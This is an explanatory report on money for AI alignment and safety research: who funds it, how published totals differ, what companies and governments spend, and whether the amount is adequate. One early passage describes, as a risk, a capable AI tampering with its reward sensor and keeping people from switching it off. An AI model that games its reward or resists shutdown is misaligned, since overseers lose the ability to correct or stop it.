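# The dispute over money for AI alignment research: how much has been spent, what else it could have paid for, and what it has bought

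## Who pays for alignment research, and why they began

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The work exists because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system directly. They train it against a signal they can measure, and a system can score well on that signal while doing something its developers never wanted. Karnofsky described how this could happen in his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A program from the company DeepMind had learned to play Atari games by choosing controller inputs that raised the score, which served as its "reward". A far more capable system, acting outside a video game, could alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, then keep anyone from switching the system off. That would solve the problem exactly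 as the programmers had stated it. Early testing might never reveal this behavior, because only a sophisticated system could manage it.

AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment research, security, policy work, staff training and the testing of systems for dangerous abilities. Most published totals cover all of AI safety, so they overstate spending on alignment. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. Some techniques count as both alignment and capabilities work. For example, training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers makes it better at following instructions and easier to sell.

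Philanthropies, AI companies and governments all pay for alignment research. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its biggest AI safety grant so far, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. AI companies employ their own alignment researchers and sometimes pay outsiders. OpenAI (2026), for instance, announced a pilot fellowship for external safety and alignment researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

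The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers up to £1 million each, in 2025. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Some of that money is private. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put it at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A single grant can therefore combine money from the government, a charity and an AI company.

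### The first donors

Private donors were early to this work. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, to pass on to researchers, according to an early survey of the field by Open Philanthropy. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, gave the institute $1 million at about the same time, Forbes India reported. Cryptocurrency money came later. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, received $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025.

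Moskovitz made his money co-founding Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna left a reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work out how to give the fortune away. She interviewed hundreds of experts over a year. Many advised her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She ignored the advice because she thought donors from wealthy and healthy backgrounds would then miss the people who most needed help.

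Tuna's approach was close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving does most good. She told Forbes India that she prefers to stress the ideas over the label. The movement's followers have tended to back cheap, well-tested help for poor people, such as malaria prevention, and work against existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the early alignment money came from people in or near the movement, and in 2016 Karnofsky observed that most of the few organisations working on AI risk had connections to it.

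Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It made its first AI grants in 2015, and in 2016 Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, made AI risk a main priority. At first it committed mostly senior staff time, because he was not sure there were any very large grants to make in the field yet. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI.

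The 2025 name change marked an effort to attract other donors. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, but only a little over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna and Moskovitz fund much AI safety work, but the largest share of their giving to date has gone to global health, the most obvious alternative use of the money.

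Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* ranks the fund second to Open Philanthropy, with about $53 million for AI safety projects. Its median grant is $100,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

For a few months, the FTX Future Fund looked as if it would overtake Tallinn's. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the fund had given about $20 million to AI safety projects by June and estimates, from the fund's grants database, that the total reached about $32 million by August. The grants ranged from $30,000 in prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit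 building an AI research assistant, and included $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine at Cornell University.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients of donations that had arrived after 11 August had to return them as part of the bankruptcy process. Groups that had planned around the money also faced the risk that promised grants might never arrive. The $32 million figure may be too high, because the fund may not have paid every grant in its database.

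### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that donors should not leave AI safety to the companies that build AI, because competition pushes each company to spend less on it than would be good for everyone. A company that makes its systems more capable collects the reward quickly and keeps it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. A donor with nothing to sell can fill part of the gap in safety spending.

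That argument applies to many problems, and Coefficient Giving chooses among them with three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money it already attracts, chiefly from other philanthropists. Tractability is how much progress more money would bring. All three are stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, which nobody can measure directly for most causes. Neglectedness matters because funding has diminishing returns, since the earlier dollars usually go to the better projects. An extra $1 million adds 10% to the budget of a $10 million field, but 0.1% to the budget of a $1 billion field.

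Karnofsky applied the criteria to AI in 2016. On importance, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the results to be mostly good, but thought they might be catastrophic through misuse by people seeking power or through accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. His impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. But he argued that the stakes were so high that AI still ranked ahead of the policy causes Open Philanthropy had looked at, even after a heavy discount for the odds. A critic can accept all of those estimates and still reject the conclusion if they don't think a small probability of an enormous loss should outweigh a near-certain smaller good.

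The risks also seemed neglected. Only a few organisations worked on them, and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning researchers. Karnofsky knew of only one private funder of comparable size, Musk, who had by then turned most of his attention to OpenAI.

His biggest reservation had been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He became less concerned about this because, if there was a real chance of it arriving within 20 years, existing methods might still be in use by then, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on whatever the date. He also thought it would be easy to do harm. In his view, publicity about AI risk had already contributed to crude media coverage, and it could lead to premature or counterproductive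 regulation.

Coefficient Giving alone is now on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, a commitment being money promised, often over several years. The argument that few people fund the field is therefore weaker than it was in 2016. Coefficient Giving now argues instead that transformative AI may be only a few years off, and that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also written in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has come to weigh tractability less than its other two criteria, because chances to make progress open and close without warning and causes that had looked hopeless had surprised its staff.

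Coefficient Giving uses the criteria to select causes, but its two halves choose grants within those causes differently. Global health staff convert a grant's expected results into years of healthy life and hold them to a numerical bar. No equivalent exists for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, so for causes of that kind Coefficient Giving relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. It also does not compare malaria nets and alignment research on a single scale. Berger says it splits the budget according to how much weight its leaders give to each underlying set of values.

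### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), published about a month before Karnofsky announced the AI priority, explains why a donor might fund work without good evidence. Suppose one grant of $1 million will certainly prevent 500 early deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The second grant would prevent an expected 0.1 × 5,000, or 500, deaths, so a donor who cares only about expected results should be indifferent between the two, and should prefer the gamble if its payoff were slightly larger. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would support projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible success was large enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes accounted for most of what philanthropy had achieved, much as a few companies account for most of a venture capitalist's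 returns.

Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's support for early work on the contraceptive pill. A funder who insisted on strong evidence would probably have turned both down, since strong evidence tends to exist only where somebody else has already paid to gather it. The examples are limited evidence for bold grants, because they are famous for having worked and nobody has a list of the equally bold grants that came to nothing. Karnofsky also noted that he had picked them for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good.

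The typical grant is a nearly useless measure of a funder of this kind. In a portfolio of gambles like the one above, the median grant achieves nothing even when every decision was sound. It is also a poor guide to where the money went. In figures up to early 2025, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, because a few large grants pull the average up. The $160 million for Resolution equals about 620 grants of median size, and its success or failure will matter more than the results of several hundred small grants.

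The funder is still open to criticism. Open Philanthropy's total spending and average grant size imply roughly 200 AI safety grants. If each had an independent 10% chance of a large success, the odds of seeing none would be less than one in a billion, so a record with no large successes would be strong evidence against the funder's choices. If each had a 1% chance, such a record would occur about 13% of the time and would be much weaker evidence. Judging the funder therefore depends on knowing what chance of success it assumed when it made the grants, and on having some way to recognise a large success. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because if many alignment projects share one mistaken idea about how advanced AI will work, they will fail together.

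An online proposal, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study counting the successful grants. It described hits-based giving as an approach where 90% of grants have no impact. That is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who had stated the risk of failure he would accept on a single grant, not the share of all grants he expected to fail. But the request was reasonable, because a funder that expects most of its grants to fail owes outsiders some account of the ones that succeed.

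### Four complaints

Critics of alignment spending make four complaints, and these critics do not all want the same remedy. Some say the amount is wrong, usually that it is tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Others say the money was needed more elsewhere. This objection is about opportunity cost, the value of the best use that a donor gave up, and it is especially strong against a foundation that could have funded more malaria prevention.

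A third group holds that the money bought little. Companies might have done some of the same research anyway, so to answer this group a funder has to show counterfactual impact, meaning a difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grants. The last complaint is that the money did harm, by helping to produce more capable AI sooner or by giving a reputation for safety to companies racing to build it. These critics point to the 2017 grant to OpenAI. If they are also right about the rest of the portfolio, a larger budget would have made things worse.

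## How much has been spent, and what the totals count

Published totals for spending on AI safety run from a few hundred million dollars to almost $6 billion. They differ mostly because people counted different things, and much less because people disagreed about what any one funder gave. The field has no official accounts. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity funded largely by grants, writes in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that it is hard to know exactly how much philanthropic money has gone into the field.

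### What goes into a total

The total depends on whether it counts alignment research alone or all of AI safety, and grant records rarely separate the two. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI trustworthy. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the grant record, the money was for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. The whole grant can count as AI safety spending, but the record doesn't break the amount down by purpose, so anyone counting only alignment research has to guess its share.

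The FAR.AI grant also runs for three years, so it could add $28.7 million to the total for 2025 or a little under $10 million to each of three years. Coefficient Giving describes a three-year, $68 million renewal of its support for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress. Epoch's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third, so a count of commitments would show three times as much for 2026 as a count of payments. Neither sum belongs in a total for alignment research, because Epoch works on benchmarks, data and the economics of AI.

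Large commitments also make the yearly figures uneven. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some totals cover one year and others cover a decade, a difference that headlines often omit. Totals can also double-count money that passes from one funder to another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, so adding both funders' grants would count that money twice. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, compiled by Stephen McAleese, avoids this by leaving out Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund.

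Most totals include only philanthropic spending. Companies and governments publish much less about what they spend on safety, and their safety research is often hard to separate from their other work.

### The yearly figures

The oldest estimates come from people in or near effective altruism. McAleese cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017, by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and about $40 million for 2019, by 80,000 Hours. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. McAleese's own 2023 figures for the three main funds total about $80 million, with $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

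Coefficient's published figures for its own work begin with 2024. A broader total for 2025 and 2026 combines figures for eleven funders, including Coefficient, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of these figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Year | Amount | Whose money | What the amount covers |
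|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9M | the whole field | estimated AI safety spending |
| 2019 | about $40M | effective altruist funders | AI safety, from Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| 2023 | about $80M | three main funds | AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient Giving | commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351M | Coefficient Giving | as for 2024 |
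| 2025 | about $550M | eleven funders | AI safety broadly, with some double counting |
| 2026 | over $1B expected | Coefficient Giving | as for 2024 |
| 2026 | about $1.8B expected | eleven funders | AI safety broadly, with some double counting |

The rows of the table measure different things, so they don't show that spending grew two-hundredfold in nine years. The first row is an estimate of what the field spent, and the last is a forecast of what funders will promise or give. Only the three Coefficient rows are directly comparable. Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to almost triple in 2026, but its grantees' spending has probably grown more slowly, since many of the newest grants are large and last for years.

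Coefficient does not state whether its figures include grants for AI policy. Its public grants list gives a higher number for 2025, about $400 million across 226 grants. The $550 million total includes this higher number, which is the sum of every public grant under two of Coefficient's funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Those funds are probably broader than the work counted in the $351 million. The second, as its name suggests, isn't confined to AI. Any grants that Coefficient has not published would be missing from the list and make its total lower, so the two numbers can't be reconciled exactly from public information.

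The other funders are much smaller. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. The 2026 total relies partly on weak projections. Longview's expected $350 million is double the growth in its website's running total during the first half of the year, which will be an overestimate if large gifts arrived early. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is projected from $130 million in announced grants, and its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

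Double counting affects the total less than these projections do. Some of the smaller funds share donors with the larger ones. Lightcone Commons, for example, is a new fund with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. But the smaller funds together account for less than $50 million of the $1.8 billion.

A figure for Coefficient's giving across all causes suggests that its 2026 commitments are well above its payments. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. But it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, has already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, and has raised its 2026 allocation to the charities GiveWell recommends to $1 billion. These three items total more than $2 billion before any money for farm animals or scientific research. The $2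 billion is most likely closer to the year's payments, although it may just be a rounded number given to a journalist.

### The critics' totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a critic of what she calls AI panic, has produced the best-known totals on the other side. Her work reached a larger audience in 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited it to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

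Her totals have grown from half a billion dollars to nearly three billion, partly because funders gave more and partly because she counted more kinds of money. At the end of 2023, she wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She excluded money for nearer-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

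McAleese, who wanted to help people find funding for safety work, disagrees with Weiss-Blatt about whether the money was well spent, but his figures give a similar total. Updated a year later, they add up to about $430 million for the same four funders, which differs from Weiss-Blatt's estimate by less than a fifth.

The next increase came from a single donation of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt noted that two summaries of the public data had left it out. Adding it raised their totals from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. When Fortune (2025) described her work, the total was more than $1 billion.

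The $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency that the institute received in 2021. McAleese mentions the gift but leaves it out of his chart. One argument for including it is that the institute is among the field's most prominent organisations and has the money at its disposal. But the figure is for money received rather than spent, and the institute does a great deal besides research, such as organising the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The gift makes up more than half of the lower of Weiss-Blatt's two revised totals.

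Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 reached $2.879 billion by combining past grants, transfers and projections, so a reader who took the total as money already spent would be badly misled. Transfers between funders add no new money to the field, and projected money has not been spent yet. Other figures give a similar total, though Weiss-Blatt did not necessarily add it up this way. The four funders had given about $430 million by early 2025, and the eleven funders gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026. Those sum to about $2.8 billion, nearly two-thirds of which is the forecast for 2026.

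### The $43 billion machine

The largest total comes from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a populist-conservative advocacy group. The group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) dates the report to late April 2026. The report's summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary, the network has already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion.

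About two-thirds of the $5.9 billion, or $3.9 billion, is Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes. McAleese found that AI safety had received about $336 million, or 12%, of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given by early 2025. Adding Coefficient's figures for 2025, $351 million for AI safety out of a little over $1 billion, brings the totals to roughly $690 million out of $3.8 billion. So less than a fifth of the $3.9 billion probably went to AI safety of any kind. Much of the rest paid for global health and farm animal welfare.

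The remaining $2 billion or so is harder to trace. The summary names Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried among the other donors and mentions more than $611 million in political giving, but doesn't make clear how much of that is included in the $5.9 billion. None of this measures research spending. Adding up everything a group of donors has given is a reasonable way to study their influence, which was the report's subject, but the total is misleading when others present it as the cost of AI safety or as political spending.

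In the Bull Moose Project's own press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, Buzzetti described $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The political donations in the group's own summary equal only about a tenth of that, and the description would count malaria nets as a left-wing cause. The New York Post then presented the $5.9 billion as evidence that AI "doomers" had been spending a fortune. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the Post's account deceptive.

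Pirate Wires, another critical outlet, put 2025 giving by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion. Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes that year, so if it is one of the six, this total must also be largely money for other causes.

The $37.8 billion in pledges is even further from being spent. Much of it comes from promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is company stock. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. If all $37.8 billion were in Anthropic stock, an 80% fall would leave about $7.6 billion. The donors have also not said how much of the money will go to AI safety, let alone to alignment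 research.

### What companies spend

AI companies employ many alignment researchers, but the totals seldom include what the companies spend on this work. McAleese had little data to go on when he estimated that spending for 2023. He asked what it would cost to run each company's safety team as an independent nonprofit, multiplied the size of the team by the typical salary, and doubled the result.

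The doubling accounts for costs other than wages. Taxes, insurance and pensions add about 30% to the cost of an employee, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese checked this against two nonprofits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, a lab that runs experiments on AI models. He settled on doubling wages as a rule of thumb.

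| Company | Safety team | Cost per employee | Estimated yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6M–$15M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9M–$20M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2M–$32M |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2M–$5.5M |

The midpoint of each team's range is about $5 million for DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, a small London startup. The total is roughly $30 million. McAleese's model, which treated the inputs as uncertain, gave $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That range is narrower than the one produced by adding up all the lowest figures and all the highest, because the four companies are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme.

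McAleese's inputs are rough. Doubling the $360,000 salary he used for Anthropic gives $720,000, not $600,000, and correcting that alone would add about $3 million. Team size matters more, because he used a figure of 164 employees for Anthropic, which has grown enormously since. At $600,000 each, every additional hundred safety researchers would add $60 million a year, nearly twice his total for all four companies.

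The most serious omission is computing power, or compute. The multiplier of two comes from nonprofits, and McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI can spend much more on compute. A safety researcher at a company may run experiments on the newest models, and salary figures don't include the cost of those experiments. Compute is now a large expense for independent researchers too, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets.

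Even a company willing to disclose its spending would struggle to give a single figure for safety, because some work, such as training on human ratings, serves both alignment and the product. Counting the full cost of that training as safety spending would give a huge figure, and counting none of it would leave out one of the field's best-known techniques. McAleese avoids this problem by counting only people on safety teams, so the estimate leaves out safety work done by anyone else.

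Investment in companies with safety in their names is a more extreme case of the same problem. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Its stated goal is to build superintelligence and make it safe. If all that capital counted as alignment funding, it would exceed every philanthropic total, but the company also intends to advance capabilities, and its investors expect a return. For Conjecture, which had raised $25 million, McAleese counted only the estimated cost of its safety team.

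Companies also fund outside research, and those sums are easier to count. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research, and an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, mainly for new ways of testing models. McAleese lists both separately from the $32 million.

### Government money

Government figures can include spending on work other than alignment research. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities as well as funding research, so its budget is not a measure of alignment spending. The institute's £27 million Alignment Project is much closer to the narrow definition, but it includes money from OpenAI, which would be counted twice if the full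 amount were added to a list of company donations.

Counting a broad research programme in full can distort a spending total more than counting a donation twice. In 2022 the UK's main research funding body announced £117 million to train doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one priority, alongside health, agriculture, defence and several others. Including the whole programme would add four times the first round of the Alignment Project to the British total, even though most of the money was for students working on other topics.

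In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, with $15 million from the government and $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that a draft bill of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute. Congress would still have to pass the bill and appropriate the money separately. The centre's job under the bill would include licensing outside auditors of AI companies, which is useful for safety but isn't alignment research.

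University spending is the hardest to count, because governments fund much research that bears on alignment but isn't labelled as alignment research. McAleese's estimates of the academic contribution range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on whether he included researchers outside effective altruism. His best guess was about $1 million in a normal year. He also cites an estimate that includes academic work on subjects such as transparency and robustness. Even after a heavy discount for relevance, that estimate puts the academic contribution about equal to that of effective altruism. Better accounting would not resolve the difference, because it depends on which research is considered relevant.

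### A range for alignment research alone

A low estimate for 2025 can start from money that clearly paid for technical research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences launched a $10 million programme. The Alignment Project's first round adds about $36 million. Together these come to a little over $120 million. Some of it will be spent in later years, and the Redwood grant may overlap with the $40 million, so $100 million is a safer low estimate.

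The high end depends on a guess about how much of the $550 million from the eleven funders went to alignment research. If half did, and the rest went to policy, security, training and measurement, the total with the Alignment Project would be a little over $300 million. No funder publishes a breakdown that would show whether half is right.

A reasonable estimate of philanthropic and government funding for alignment research in 2025 is therefore $100 million to $300 million, mostly in commitments. This excludes companies' spending on their own research. McAleese's $32 million estimate of that spending is too old and leaves out too much to use here, and the true amount could easily exceed everything that outside funders gave.

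Three of Coefficient's grants for 2026 already total about $240 million: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Half of the expected $1.8 billion would be $900 million. Organisations will not spend either sum in a single year. If the commitments last two to three years on average, they will support between $80 million and $450 million of alignment research a year, on top of whatever remains from earlier grants.

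## Whether the sum is too small beside spending on AI itself

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). On the broadest estimate, philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in the same year, or about 0.25% of the companies' figure.

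People who think safety is underfunded often start from a comparison like this one. They argue that advanced AI carries a large risk of catastrophe, that safety work receives a tiny share of the money spent on AI, and that early money in a neglected field does more good than later money. They conclude that donors, companies and governments should spend more on safety.

### How small the share is

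The 0.25% figure compares philanthropic money, which mostly pays people, with capital spending, which buys buildings and chips that last for years. Many of those buildings and chips will serve paying customers, and some have little to do with AI. The figure also leaves out whatever the companies spend on safety themselves.

Safety's share is much larger when measured against research alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a company figure that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in one week of 2026. The share can be larger still when measured by staff. McAleese's 2023 estimate assumed that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety.

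| Safety work | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8B expected from philanthropy in 2026 | $725B of planned capital spending | 0.25% |
| $80M–$450M a year of alignment research supported by 2026 commitments | the same $725B | 0.01%–0.06% |
| Anthropic's safety compute, one week of 2026 | its research compute | about 6% |
| Anthropic's safety staff, 2023 | all its employees | 6%–24% |

Anthropic isn't typical, since it presents itself as a company focused on safety, and one week may not represent a year. The 6% also leaves out the compute used to serve customers. Gan also cites an estimate that research took 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. At that share, safety would get about 3.6% of the total, which is still more than ten times the headline ratio.

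The trend also depends on the measure. In 2025 the four companies spent about $410 billion and the eleven largest safety funders gave about $550 million, a ratio of 0.13%. The ratio has nearly doubled in a year, while the gap in dollars has grown by more than $300 billion, so each side of the dispute can cite the change that supports it.

### What another dollar would do

The ratio of alignment spending to AI spending does not measure how much good another dollar for alignment would do. If the four companies cancelled half their data centres, the ratio would double, but the quality of the safety projects waiting for money would not change. Spending on AI still matters to the argument because it may bring dangerous systems sooner, which would leave less time for research and make each year of it more valuable. That claim about how fast AI will improve needs its own evidence.

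The premise about early money depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of a budget produces the same extra benefit, an extra dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so on that assumption an extra dollar now does about a sixth of the good it did two years ago. But today's models are also far more capable, so researchers can study problems that earlier models were too weak to show. Returns could therefore have stayed high, provided that the field can hire enough good people to use the money.

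Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research, such as work that stops a chatbot from inventing answers, so a donor who funds it may only replace money that companies would have spent. Companies have less reason to study failures that would appear only in much more capable systems, or to pay for results that their rivals can copy. The case for outside funding is therefore strongest for particular kinds of research, and a ratio for the whole field doesn't show which kinds those are.

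Some of that research is cheap. A mathematician working on alignment theory needs a salary, colleagues and an ordinary computer, so the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute could be about the right amount, even though it would be a tiny part of a data centre budget. Comparing alignment funding with company spending is more informative for researchers who train and test large models, because they need far more money and are trying to buy or borrow the same chips as the companies.

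The premise about risk rests mainly on expert opinion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases. The estimates also cover more than misalignment. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted could still help a terrorist design a virus, so alignment research can remove only part of the risk.

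### Jones's estimate of the right amount

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate how much a society should spend. He started from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. He compared this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

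Jones's main results count only people alive today, so the argument doesn't depend on the welfare of future generations. This matters because many critics of effective altruism object to calculations that give great weight to trillions of people who may never exist.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. The best level of spending satisfies this equation:

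s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tried deliberately low values. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and v at 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of income.

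For a fuller answer, he had to specify how spending affects the risk. He assumed that the risk starts at 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part, with further spending achieving progressively less. Nobody has measured how much of the risk from AI is removable or how quickly spending would reduce it. With these values, the model's best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

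Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if the removable share of the risk is cut to a fifth of its assumed value, or if the starting risk is 0.1%.

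The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's starting point. Ten years at that rate would cost about 1.6 years of income and remove a third of a 1% risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, much less than one year's income. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how much risk it removes, but only one year when he weighs its cost against the value of life. This difference in units appears to cause the mismatch.

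Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the best amount to spend to zero at a 1% risk. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Risks of 5% and 10% are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers, so anyone who accepts the survey still has a case for enormous spending. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would need another reason to spend, such as concern for future generations or better evidence that the money works.

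Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say precisely what the right number was. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), used the result more boldly, to argue that safety needs over a thousand times more money ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). One percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, is roughly 530 times what the eleven funders gave in 2025 and 160 times what they expect to give in 2026. A thousandfold shortfall therefore requires either a higher target or a narrower count of current spending.

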